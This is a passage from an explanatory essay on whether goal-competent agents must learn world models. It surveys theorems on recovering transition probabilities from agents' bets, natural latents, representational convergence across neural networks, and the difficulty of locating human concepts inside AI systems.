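Nayebi used this formula to replace the requirement of competence at every goal with a requirement of low average regret over a set of test goals. This is much closer to how people evaluate real agents, but the errors in the recovered model are then small only on average.

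If the robot can't see where it is, its choices may depend on several possible locations, and an observer can't attribute them to one transition. Cifuentes extended the theorem to this case, but the goals still refer to the true states and have no time limit. A robot in complete darkness could therefore satisfy them by betting correctly at the start and then moving at random until it had made enough attempts, without knowing when it had finished. It would need to know the transition probabilities to bet correctly, but it wouldn't need to know where it was. Cifuentes notes that if the goals referred only to what the agent observes, and every state looked the same, an optimal agent would not need to know the transition probabilities.

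Nayebi instead asks what an agent must remember about its observations. Each test prescribes some actions and asks the agent to bet on what it will observe afterwards. Simple bets for or against an event show only whether the agent considers it more likely than not, so the agent can bet the same way whether the probability is 60% or 90%. To recover the probability itself, the test has to offer the agent a choice between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. If the agent prefers the event to a 70% lottery but not to an 80% one, the event's probability is likely between 70% and 80%.

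With K evenly spaced lotteries and an average regret of δ, the mean squared error of the recovered probabilities is at most 2δ + 1/(4K²). For example, with ten lotteries and an average regret of 0.001, the root-mean-square error is at most about 0.07.

The same approach shows when an agent needs memory. Suppose two corridors look identical, but moving forward reaches the charger 90% of the time in one and 10% of the time in the other. The robot can tell them apart only by remembering how it got there. If its memory is the same in both, it has to make the same bet in both, and its regret averages 0.44. If a quarter of its tests involve such corridors, its overall regret is at least 0.11. A robot with lower regret must remember something that distinguishes at least some of them. The experiments found that transformers represented the hidden states of simple machines, and this result adds a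 proof that agents with certain tasks cannot do well without such distinctions.

Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, handle hidden states differently. They assume that the environment can restart, so an observer can recreate the same history and question the agent repeatedly. An agent that is optimal at a rich enough class of goals must then contain a predictive model of what it will observe. The observer can also accept different histories that leave the agent with nearly the same beliefs, which adds a small, limited error but takes exponentially less work.

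All these models describe what happens when the agent acts, whereas causal states capture only correlations. But the models still leave some causal questions open. If the robot moved and reached the charger, its transition probabilities don't determine whether it would have got there on that occasion by waiting. Richens and colleagues add that when two features of the environment change together, the transition probabilities generally don't determine whether one causes the other.

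### The choice of goals does most of the work

The theorem of Richens and colleagues is less surprising than its title suggests, because an agent that always bets correctly on how often something will happen must have information about how often it happens. The goals in the theorem test every transition in turn. Harwood and colleagues object that this class of goals feels unnatural and that succeeding at it amounts to modelling the individual transition probabilities. The theorem is still useful because it applies to any agent, however it works inside, and because the goals are fairly simple, but the model it yields is complete only because the goals cover every transition.

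For example, if the list of states for the robot in the hall includes the colour of the walls, the class of goals includes "reach the hall while its walls are red", and a competent robot has to know how often the colour changes. If its owner only ever gives it goals about places, its model can omit the colour. Similarly, by the earlier theorem, only the true model gives correct updates for all policies and functions. In both cases, the model has to be complete because the requirement covers every goal, or every policy and function, and the person who lists the states decides what a complete model includes.

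Nayebi acknowledges this and describes the necessary structure as relative to the tasks. No theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make a distinction that its tasks never test. Nayebi also derives conditions under which two agents must make the same distinctions, but these too require the agents to have the same tests.

Even an agent's choices across the full class of goals can fail to reveal rare events. Suppose moving has a 0.1% chance of sending the robot down a flight of stairs. At a depth of 101 with δ = 0.1, the error bound is about 0.5 percentage points, nearly five times that probability. With 50 attempts, a perfect robot bets that it will never fall, and it would make the same bet at any probability of falling below about 1.4%. We can't tell a risk this small from no risk by looking at a perfect agent's choices until the goals become much longer.

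This is partly because every failed goal counts as equally bad. An owner who would lose the robot if it fell has good reason to want it to distinguish 0.1% from 1%. With a reward that penalized falls heavily, that difference could matter after a single step, if it determined whether the robot should move or wait. An agent whose tasks treat rare transitions as ordinary failures may therefore not learn them, even if people consider them the most important facts about the environment.

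### Does the agent itself have a model?

If a world model is information in an agent that can be used to predict the effects of its actions, then these theorems show that certain agents have one, but not what form it takes. A robot might contain nothing but an enormous table listing what to do for each goal and situation. An observer could recover the transition probabilities from the right entries, but no part of the robot would calculate a prediction. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they prove only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

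A table like that would be impossibly large for the full class of goals. By Cifuentes's count, the number of goals of depth 3 has over a thousand digits even in a world with two states and two actions. An agent of realistic size that could handle all of them would have to calculate its answers, and a reusable model of the environment is an obvious way to do it. This is a good reason to expect an explicit model in a very general agent, but it isn't part of the proofs, which need only a small number of goals for each transition. An agent could in principle have memorized those.

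The difference matters when the agent receives a new kind of goal. An observer could feed the recovered probabilities into a planning algorithm and find a good policy, but the agent may be unable to do this if the information is spread over thousands of separate habits.

Bad behaviour does not prove that the agent lacks a model, either. An agent might represent the transition probabilities accurately but plan badly, much as language models sometimes represent whether a statement is true but fail to use this in their answers. Lu and colleagues prove that if an agent fails at a set of goals, one can construct a false model of the environment in which the same behaviour would count as competent. Someone who assumed that the agent was competent could therefore infer the false model from its behaviour.

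### How similar are real tasks?

Current AI agents resemble the agents in these theorems in some ways. They receive goals as instructions, carry them out over many steps and often have to choose between uncertain alternatives. An agent repairing a program, for example, may have to choose between patching the existing code and rewriting it, based on which is more likely to work. Such choices are implicitly bets on the effects of its actions.

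But their tasks cover the environment very unevenly. In Lu and colleagues' example of website tasks, success often depends on a single step, such as logging in, choosing the right version of a product or submitting the order form. An agent can do well with an accurate model of those steps and a completely wrong model of the rest of the site. Lu and colleagues therefore propose testing agents one transition at a time.

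In one demonstration, they trained an agent on random walks through a maze with 625 states. They put a key and a door at transitions that had passed their test, and a pen and paper at transitions that had failed it. The agent reliably fetched the key and opened the door, but it often went round in circles when its task was to write on the paper. The test requires knowing each transition's true probability and passes only transitions where the agent's choices are consistent with it, which explains why the recovered probabilities were accurate for those that passed. The agent also planned with an explicit model, so the demonstration shows how a patchy model affects behaviour but doesn't show that good behaviour produces a model.

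*Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) adapts the theorem to agents that are competent at most tasks from a given distribution. The adapted theorem implies a partial world model that covers only afforded actions, which are those that would have their intended effect in the current state, such as picking up a block with nothing on top of it.

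They then used a language model to predict the results of moving blocks on a simulated table. Searching only the actions that the language model classified as possible gave better plans than searching all actions. With seven blocks, the average score was 0.21 for the restricted search and −0.84 for the full one, though there were only four runs of each. The experiment suggests that an incomplete model can be more useful for planning than a complete but unreliable one. It doesn't test whether competence leads agents to acquire such models.

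Real agents can also often gather information before they commit to a choice. In the theorems, the agent has to place its bet before its first attempt, so it needs to know the probabilities in advance. An agent that writes software can run the program, read the error message and try again. It may succeed at many different tasks with only a rough idea of what each change will do, because it can get the missing information from the environment. Advance knowledge is most valuable when an attempt is hard or impossible to undo, as with deleting a database or sending an email. Such tasks are closest to the ones in the theorems, and they may be a small share of what an agent practises on.

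The environments differ as well. In a finite world, an agent can return to the same state and try the same action 50 times, but the exact state of a large software project or a conversation hardly ever recurs. There, an agent can learn only how broad types of action affect broad types of situation. The theorems don't determine how it should group actions and situations into these types, which is the original compression problem.

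A present-day agent therefore probably has accurate information about those effects of its actions that its tasks often depend on, and much less about other effects. A wider range of tasks should extend this information if the new tasks depend on different effects and the agent is penalized for getting them wrong. A thousand new tasks that all depend on logging in would add very little.

Bets could help check this in practice. Nayebi suggests that the lottery method might suit the most advanced agents in open-ended settings, because it can examine one prediction at a time without assuming anything about how the environment works. An evaluator could let a coding agent choose whether its score depends on its change passing the tests or on a lottery with a 70% chance of success. The agent's choices would reveal its expectations only if it cared about the score and chose consistently, and a stated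 preference might not match the expectations that guide its work.

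## Do agents with different objectives end up with different world models?

If agents mostly know what their tasks depend on, agents with different tasks should know different things. Suppose that each morning in a harbour town, the tide is high or low, the wind strong or weak, and the market open or closed, each with probability 1/2 and independently of the others. A fisher's best plan depends on the tide and the wind, and a kite seller's depends on the wind and the market. If every combination of the two relevant features calls for a different plan, the fisher and the kite seller each need a model of at least 2 bits, and their smallest models share only the wind. Someone who does both jobs needs all three features, or 3 bits.

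The example suggests that agents with different objectives should have different world models if those objectives are narrow, but similar ones if they are broad. If there were 100 such features instead of three, and each agent's objective depended on a random selection of them, two agents that each needed 10 features would have one in common on average. Two agents that each needed 90 would have an average of 81 in common.

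Models can differ even more when an objective depends only on a combination of features. Suppose the fisher's only decision is whether to sail, and the fisher sails only if the tide is high and the wind is weak. The smallest adequate model records just "sail" or "stay", which takes 0.81 bits. A kite seller who goes out only if the wind is strong and the market is open also needs 0.81 bits. Both decisions depend on the wind, but the mutual information between the two models is only 0.12 bits, compared with 1 bit before.

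### Summaries that suit many observers

John Wentworth, who repaired the good regulator theorem, expects the world models of agents to overlap a lot even when the agents want different things. His natural abstraction hypothesis, as quoted in the GreaterWrong entry *natural abstraction*, holds that most systems affect distant parts of the world only through a few summary quantities, and that a wide variety of minds will learn to think in terms of roughly the same ones. In a gas at equilibrium, for example, the only thing you can learn about a distant region from the details of one region is its temperature.

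Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, work out when an agent can be sure that its concepts will translate into another agent's. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different hidden summaries. Alice's summary T is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once T is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂, so I(X₁;X₂|T) = 0.
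- Redundancy: either observation alone determines T, so H(T|X₁) = H(T|X₂) = 0.

Suppose one harbour lookout reports the tide and the wind, and another reports the wind and the market. The wind is a natural latent for these two reports because both contain it and nothing else connects them. The tide isn't one, because the second report doesn't reveal it.

If Alice's summary is a natural latent and Bob's satisfies mediation, then Bob's summary must determine Alice's. Mediation means that the two observations are independent once Bob's summary is known. But each observation determines Alice's summary, and two independent observations can't both determine something that still varies. So Alice's summary can't vary once Bob's is known. Bob's summary must therefore capture the wind, though it may capture much more.

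Natural latents are also the only summaries with this guarantee. Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his summary, since each trivially satisfies mediation. Alice's summary is therefore certain to translate only if X₁ and X₂ each determine it, which is the redundancy condition.

The theorem also holds approximately. In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, Carol tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes which side came up more often, then repeats this. If all biases are equally likely at the start, seeing one batch leaves only about 0.06 bits of uncertainty about the majority side in the other. Any summary that explains why the batches resemble each other must therefore nearly determine the majority side, even if it was designed to record something else, such as the bias.

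However, natural latents don't always exist. If each lookout misjudges the wind one day in ten, the true wind still explains why their reports agree, but neither report determines it, because each leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the wind. If each lookout took many independent readings, the wind would again be close to a natural latent. We should therefore expect natural latents mainly where many parts of a system carry the same information, as the parts of a gas do about its temperature.

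Goals don't appear in the theorem, but they can affect whether its assumptions hold. Alice and Bob must predict the same observations, and Bob's summary must explain all the dependence between those observations. An agent that keeps only the information its goals require may not meet either condition. For example, a baker whose sales depend only on whether the market is open doesn't need to know the wind, or why the lookouts agree about it.

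### When the tests are the same

Nayebi proves a convergence result that does depend on the agents' tasks, which are again bets on future observations. Each bet is on whether a test of those observations will succeed. With a margin of 0.2, for example, we can label every possible history of observations "for" if the test's probability of success given that history is at least 0.7, "against" if it is at most 0.3, and "unclear" otherwise. Each history then has one label per test.

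An agent whose average regret approaches zero must distinguish any two histories that call for clear bets in opposite directions on some test, like the robot's two identical-looking corridors. Nayebi also assumes that the tests include one like this for every pair of histories whose lists differ, and that the agent is minimal, meaning that it doesn't distinguish histories whose lists are the same. The agent then distinguishes two histories exactly when their lists differ. Two such agents with the same tests must therefore have the same memory states, though they may label them differently.

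So two minimal fishers will converge, while a minimal fisher and a minimal kite seller will diverge because their tests require different distinctions. Minimality is a strong assumption for trained networks. Without it, agents with the same tests still share every distinction the tests require, but they can differ in everything else.

### Do concepts depend on goals?

Critics of the natural abstraction hypothesis argue that agents share concepts mainly because the agents are alike. An agent with a black-and-white camera won't form the concept of blue, and one with unlimited memory can store every case separately instead of forming concepts. The critics also describe a game in which two agents differ only in their goals. Both see the same 6-by-6 grid of pixels and can turn each pixel black or white. One scores points for black pixels in the top half and white pixels in the bottom half, and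 the other for black pixels in the central 4-by-4 square and white pixels around it.

If both agents have to use short programs, the first will probably form the concept "top half" and the second "central square". Half of the central square lies in the top half, and so does half of the border, so knowing whether a pixel is in the top half gives no information about whether it is in the central square. The two agents have the same senses, limits and surroundings, but they need unrelated concepts.

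Defenders reply that if both agents played on the same board, each would have to understand the other's concept to predict its moves. More generally, they think the world has a limited stock of natural concepts, and that a narrow agent uses a few of them while a very general agent uses nearly all. On this view, the fisher and the kite seller can have different models without contradicting the hypothesis. But the fisher who only decides whether to sail doesn't represent the wind separately, so even the stock of concepts an agent draws from can depend on how varied its objective is.

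Defenders have a better argument in the case of the gas. Even an agent that cares only about where one particular molecule will be in an hour can use little about the gas's present state beyond its temperature, pressure and volume, because collisions soon make the other details useless for the prediction. Goals matter less when the world destroys most of the information that agents could have used. In the pixel game, no information is lost over time, so the goal alone determines which distinctions are worth making.

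Much of what people care about probably lies between these cases. Next year's harvest depends on a few slowly changing conditions, such as the state of the soil, that would interest almost any farmer. A contract's validity can depend on a single signature, which an agent with no interest in the contract could ignore.

### Are trained networks converging?

Huh, Cheung and colleagues propose in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that neural networks trained with different objectives and on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Their main argument is that a network that must do many tasks has fewer adequate representations available to it than one that does only a few. They also expect larger networks to be better at finding the best representation, and training to favour simple solutions.

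To compare two networks, Huh and colleagues look at which items each network places close together. For a photograph with a caption, they find the k photographs nearest to it in a vision model and the k captions nearest to its caption in a language model. The similarity score is

average over all items of (number of neighbours in common) / k

Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks were more similar to each other. Better language models were also more similar to vision models, even though they had been trained only on text. But the highest similarity score between a language model and a vision model was only 0.16, which means that the two shared an average of 1.6 of each item's ten nearest neighbours. That is still far above chance, which would give about 0.01 for a thousand items.

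Huh and colleagues also prove convergence in an idealized world where every event has exactly one picture and one description. They consider networks that learn to tell observations that occurred close together from observations paired at random. In such a network, the similarity of two observations a and b approaches

log [ P(a,b) / (P(a) P(b)) ]

plus a constant, where P(a,b) is how often they occur together. Two pictures occur together exactly as often as their two descriptions do, so a vision model and a language model learn the same similarities. Real sensors and captions leave things out, however, and a model can't represent what its data never contained. In a further test, more detailed captions brought the language models closer to the vision models. The proof also gives every network the same objective, so it doesn't apply to agents that want different things.

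One of their comparisons does involve a change of objective. CLIP, a vision model trained to match photographs with captions, resembled language models more closely than vision models trained only on images did. After CLIP was trained further to classify photographs, the resemblance weakened. The further training also used different data, so the objective may not be the only cause, but the result is what we would expect if a narrower task makes a representation more specialized.

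### What exactly converges?

Several studies from 2026 question how much of this convergence is real. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that larger networks can score higher on some similarity measures for reasons unrelated to what they represent. Wider layers increase the similarity that two unrelated networks show by chance. Depth can also raise the score, because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs to choose from.

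To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the captions among the photographs and recomputed the best match each time. They then counted only similarity above a threshold that shuffled data rarely exceed. For centred kernel alignment, which compares the similarities between all pairs of items, the correlation between similarity and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For the nearest-neighbour measure, it stayed at about 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which items are neighbours but not on the overall arrangement, and called this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

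In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) object that this comparison changes two things at once. The nearest-neighbour measure is local and ignores exact distances, while the other is global and uses numerical similarities. They therefore built a global measure that ignores exact distances. For each network, they found the shortest set of links that connects all the items (a minimum spanning tree), then counted how many links the two networks' trees shared. This overlap also rose with model ability, even after the same correction.

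The trend weakened when they required the linked items to be the same distance apart in both networks. They multiplied each shared link by

exp(−|ln (distance in one network / distance in the other)| / τ)

after putting the distances on a common scale. A smaller τ demands closer agreement. If the two distances differ by 10%, the link counts for 0.91 at τ = 1 but for less than 0.0001 at τ = 0.01. The stricter settings therefore require almost identical distances, which would be surprising in two networks trained separately. The result supports convergence on which things are related, and it is weaker evidence that the networks disagree about roughly how closely.

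Even the original correction is in dispute. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) found that correcting the best match over layers can itself remove the trend in the global measure, so they consider global convergence an open question. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that researchers still don't agree on what the representations are converging to.

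Networks might also become similar because they learn from photographs and texts that people chose to produce, and because many have similar architectures. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that developers often aim for human-like performance, which could push networks towards human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from similar representations and suggests that a stronger hypothesis may need to analyse representations by the tasks they serve.

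The most important limitation of this evidence for agents with different goals is that the networks all had broad objectives. Labelling thousands of kinds of object, matching photographs with captions and predicting text each reward wide knowledge of what people photograph and write about. Huh and colleagues restrict their argument to systems that do well at many tasks, and think a system built for one purpose might use shortcuts, or even representations with little connection to reality. The evidence therefore supports the prediction that broad objectives lead to similar representations, but the prediction about narrow objectives remains largely untested.

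### Choosing what to represent

Dai, Gopnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Is Worth Representing?*, studied agents that decide for themselves which concepts to put in their models. They propose that such an agent should maximize its "representational empowerment", which measures how much control it has over what it will be able to represent. In a form that can be measured from behaviour, this is

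max I(edits to the model; goals the agent can then achieve)

where the maximum is over all ways of choosing the edits. An edit that never affects which goals the agent can achieve contributes nothing, however much it would reveal about the world.

They tested the idea on 70 people who had to discover how the temperature, colour and weight of some flasks affected one another. Participants could observe the flasks in coarse, medium or fine detail, but finer observations were noisier. Later they had to bring a particular property to a target value. Medium detail was enough for these goals. People chose it 43% of the time, compared with 38% for fine and 19% for coarse, and they chose it more often with experience. Representational empowerment predicted their choices of detail better than a measure of how much each observation would reduce their uncertainty. But everybody had the same kind of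 goal, so the experiment doesn't establish that different goals lead to different models.

In another experiment, a language model proposed concepts and actions for an agent in BabyAI, a simple grid world with instructions such as picking up a key or unlocking a door. The agent scored each proposal by

reliability × (total gain in success on sample goals) − λ × (cost of keeping it)

where λ sets how heavily to penalize a larger model. It kept general actions, such as going to an object in order to pick it up, and discarded ones that worked only at a particular position. On new tasks it succeeded 47% of the time, while an agent that kept every reliable proposal succeeded 3% of the time. There were only three runs of each, but the difference is large. Having more concepts was no advantage when most of them were too specific to be useful.

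The agent failed on tasks that required placing one object next to another. All its practice goals had involved a single object or the agent's own state, such as whether it was holding something. Even when the language model proposed the concept "next to", the agent couldn't add it to its world model, because no practice goal depended on it. This is a direct example of an agent missing a concept because its goals never required it. But it isn't a clean test, because every other method also succeeded less than 15% of the time on these tasks, including the one that kept all reliable proposals. The agent was also designed to discard concepts that didn't help with its goals, unlike an ordinary network.

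### Looking for human concepts in an AI

These results matter to people who want to find out what an AI believes or to define its goals in terms of human concepts. Zhu (2026) notes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that different world models may represent different parts of the world at different levels of detail. Someone looking for a concept in an AI therefore can't assume it is there.

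If the concept is a natural latent for observations that the AI also models fully, the theorem guarantees that the AI's internal summary determines the concept. Finding the concept in that summary could still be hard, because the translation could be very complicated. If networks are similar only in which things they represent as related, one could match a human category with a group of neighbouring representations in the AI. But a threshold taken from human judgments, such as how much damage counts as serious, might fall in the wrong place.

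If an agent's objective never depended on a concept, its model may not represent that concept. For example, no decoder can recover whether the market is open from a fisher's minimal model. This failure is at least easy to notice, because the decoder does no better than chance.

A coarse or mixed representation can be more misleading. Suppose someone trains a decoder to read the wind from the fisher's model that records only "sail" or "stay". "Sail" always means weak wind. After "stay", the wind is strong two times in three, so the best guess is strong. The decoder is right 75% of the time overall. It is always right when the tide is high, but when the tide is low it always answers "strong" and is right only half the time. Someone who saw only the 75% figure could easily conclude, wrongly, that the fisher has a rough idea of the wind.

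Suppose the decoder's output becomes part of a goal, and the fisher has to raise an alarm whenever the wind is strong. The alarm would go off on every calm day with a low tide. Average accuracy on ordinary days wouldn't reveal the reason, but changing the wind while holding the tide fixed would. The same kind of test could check whether a real AI's supposed representation of a human concept still follows the concept when the things that usually accompany it change.

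The risk is probably greater for some human concepts than for others. The concept of fairness depends partly on human instincts and history, while the concept of a tree depends mostly on trees. An AI that only moves boxes in an empty warehouse has little reason to represent fairness, but a language model has much more, because people's ideas of fairness affect what they write. However, a model can represent fairness to predict people without having any goal that refers to it.

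Trained networks also often keep information their tasks don't require, so a network may represent a concept even if no objective depended on it. Developers who need to rely on a concept can make a network more likely to learn it by including tasks that depend on it. Dai and colleagues recommend more varied practice goals for this reason. In their grid world, even a few goals of putting one object beside another might have made the concept "next to" useful.
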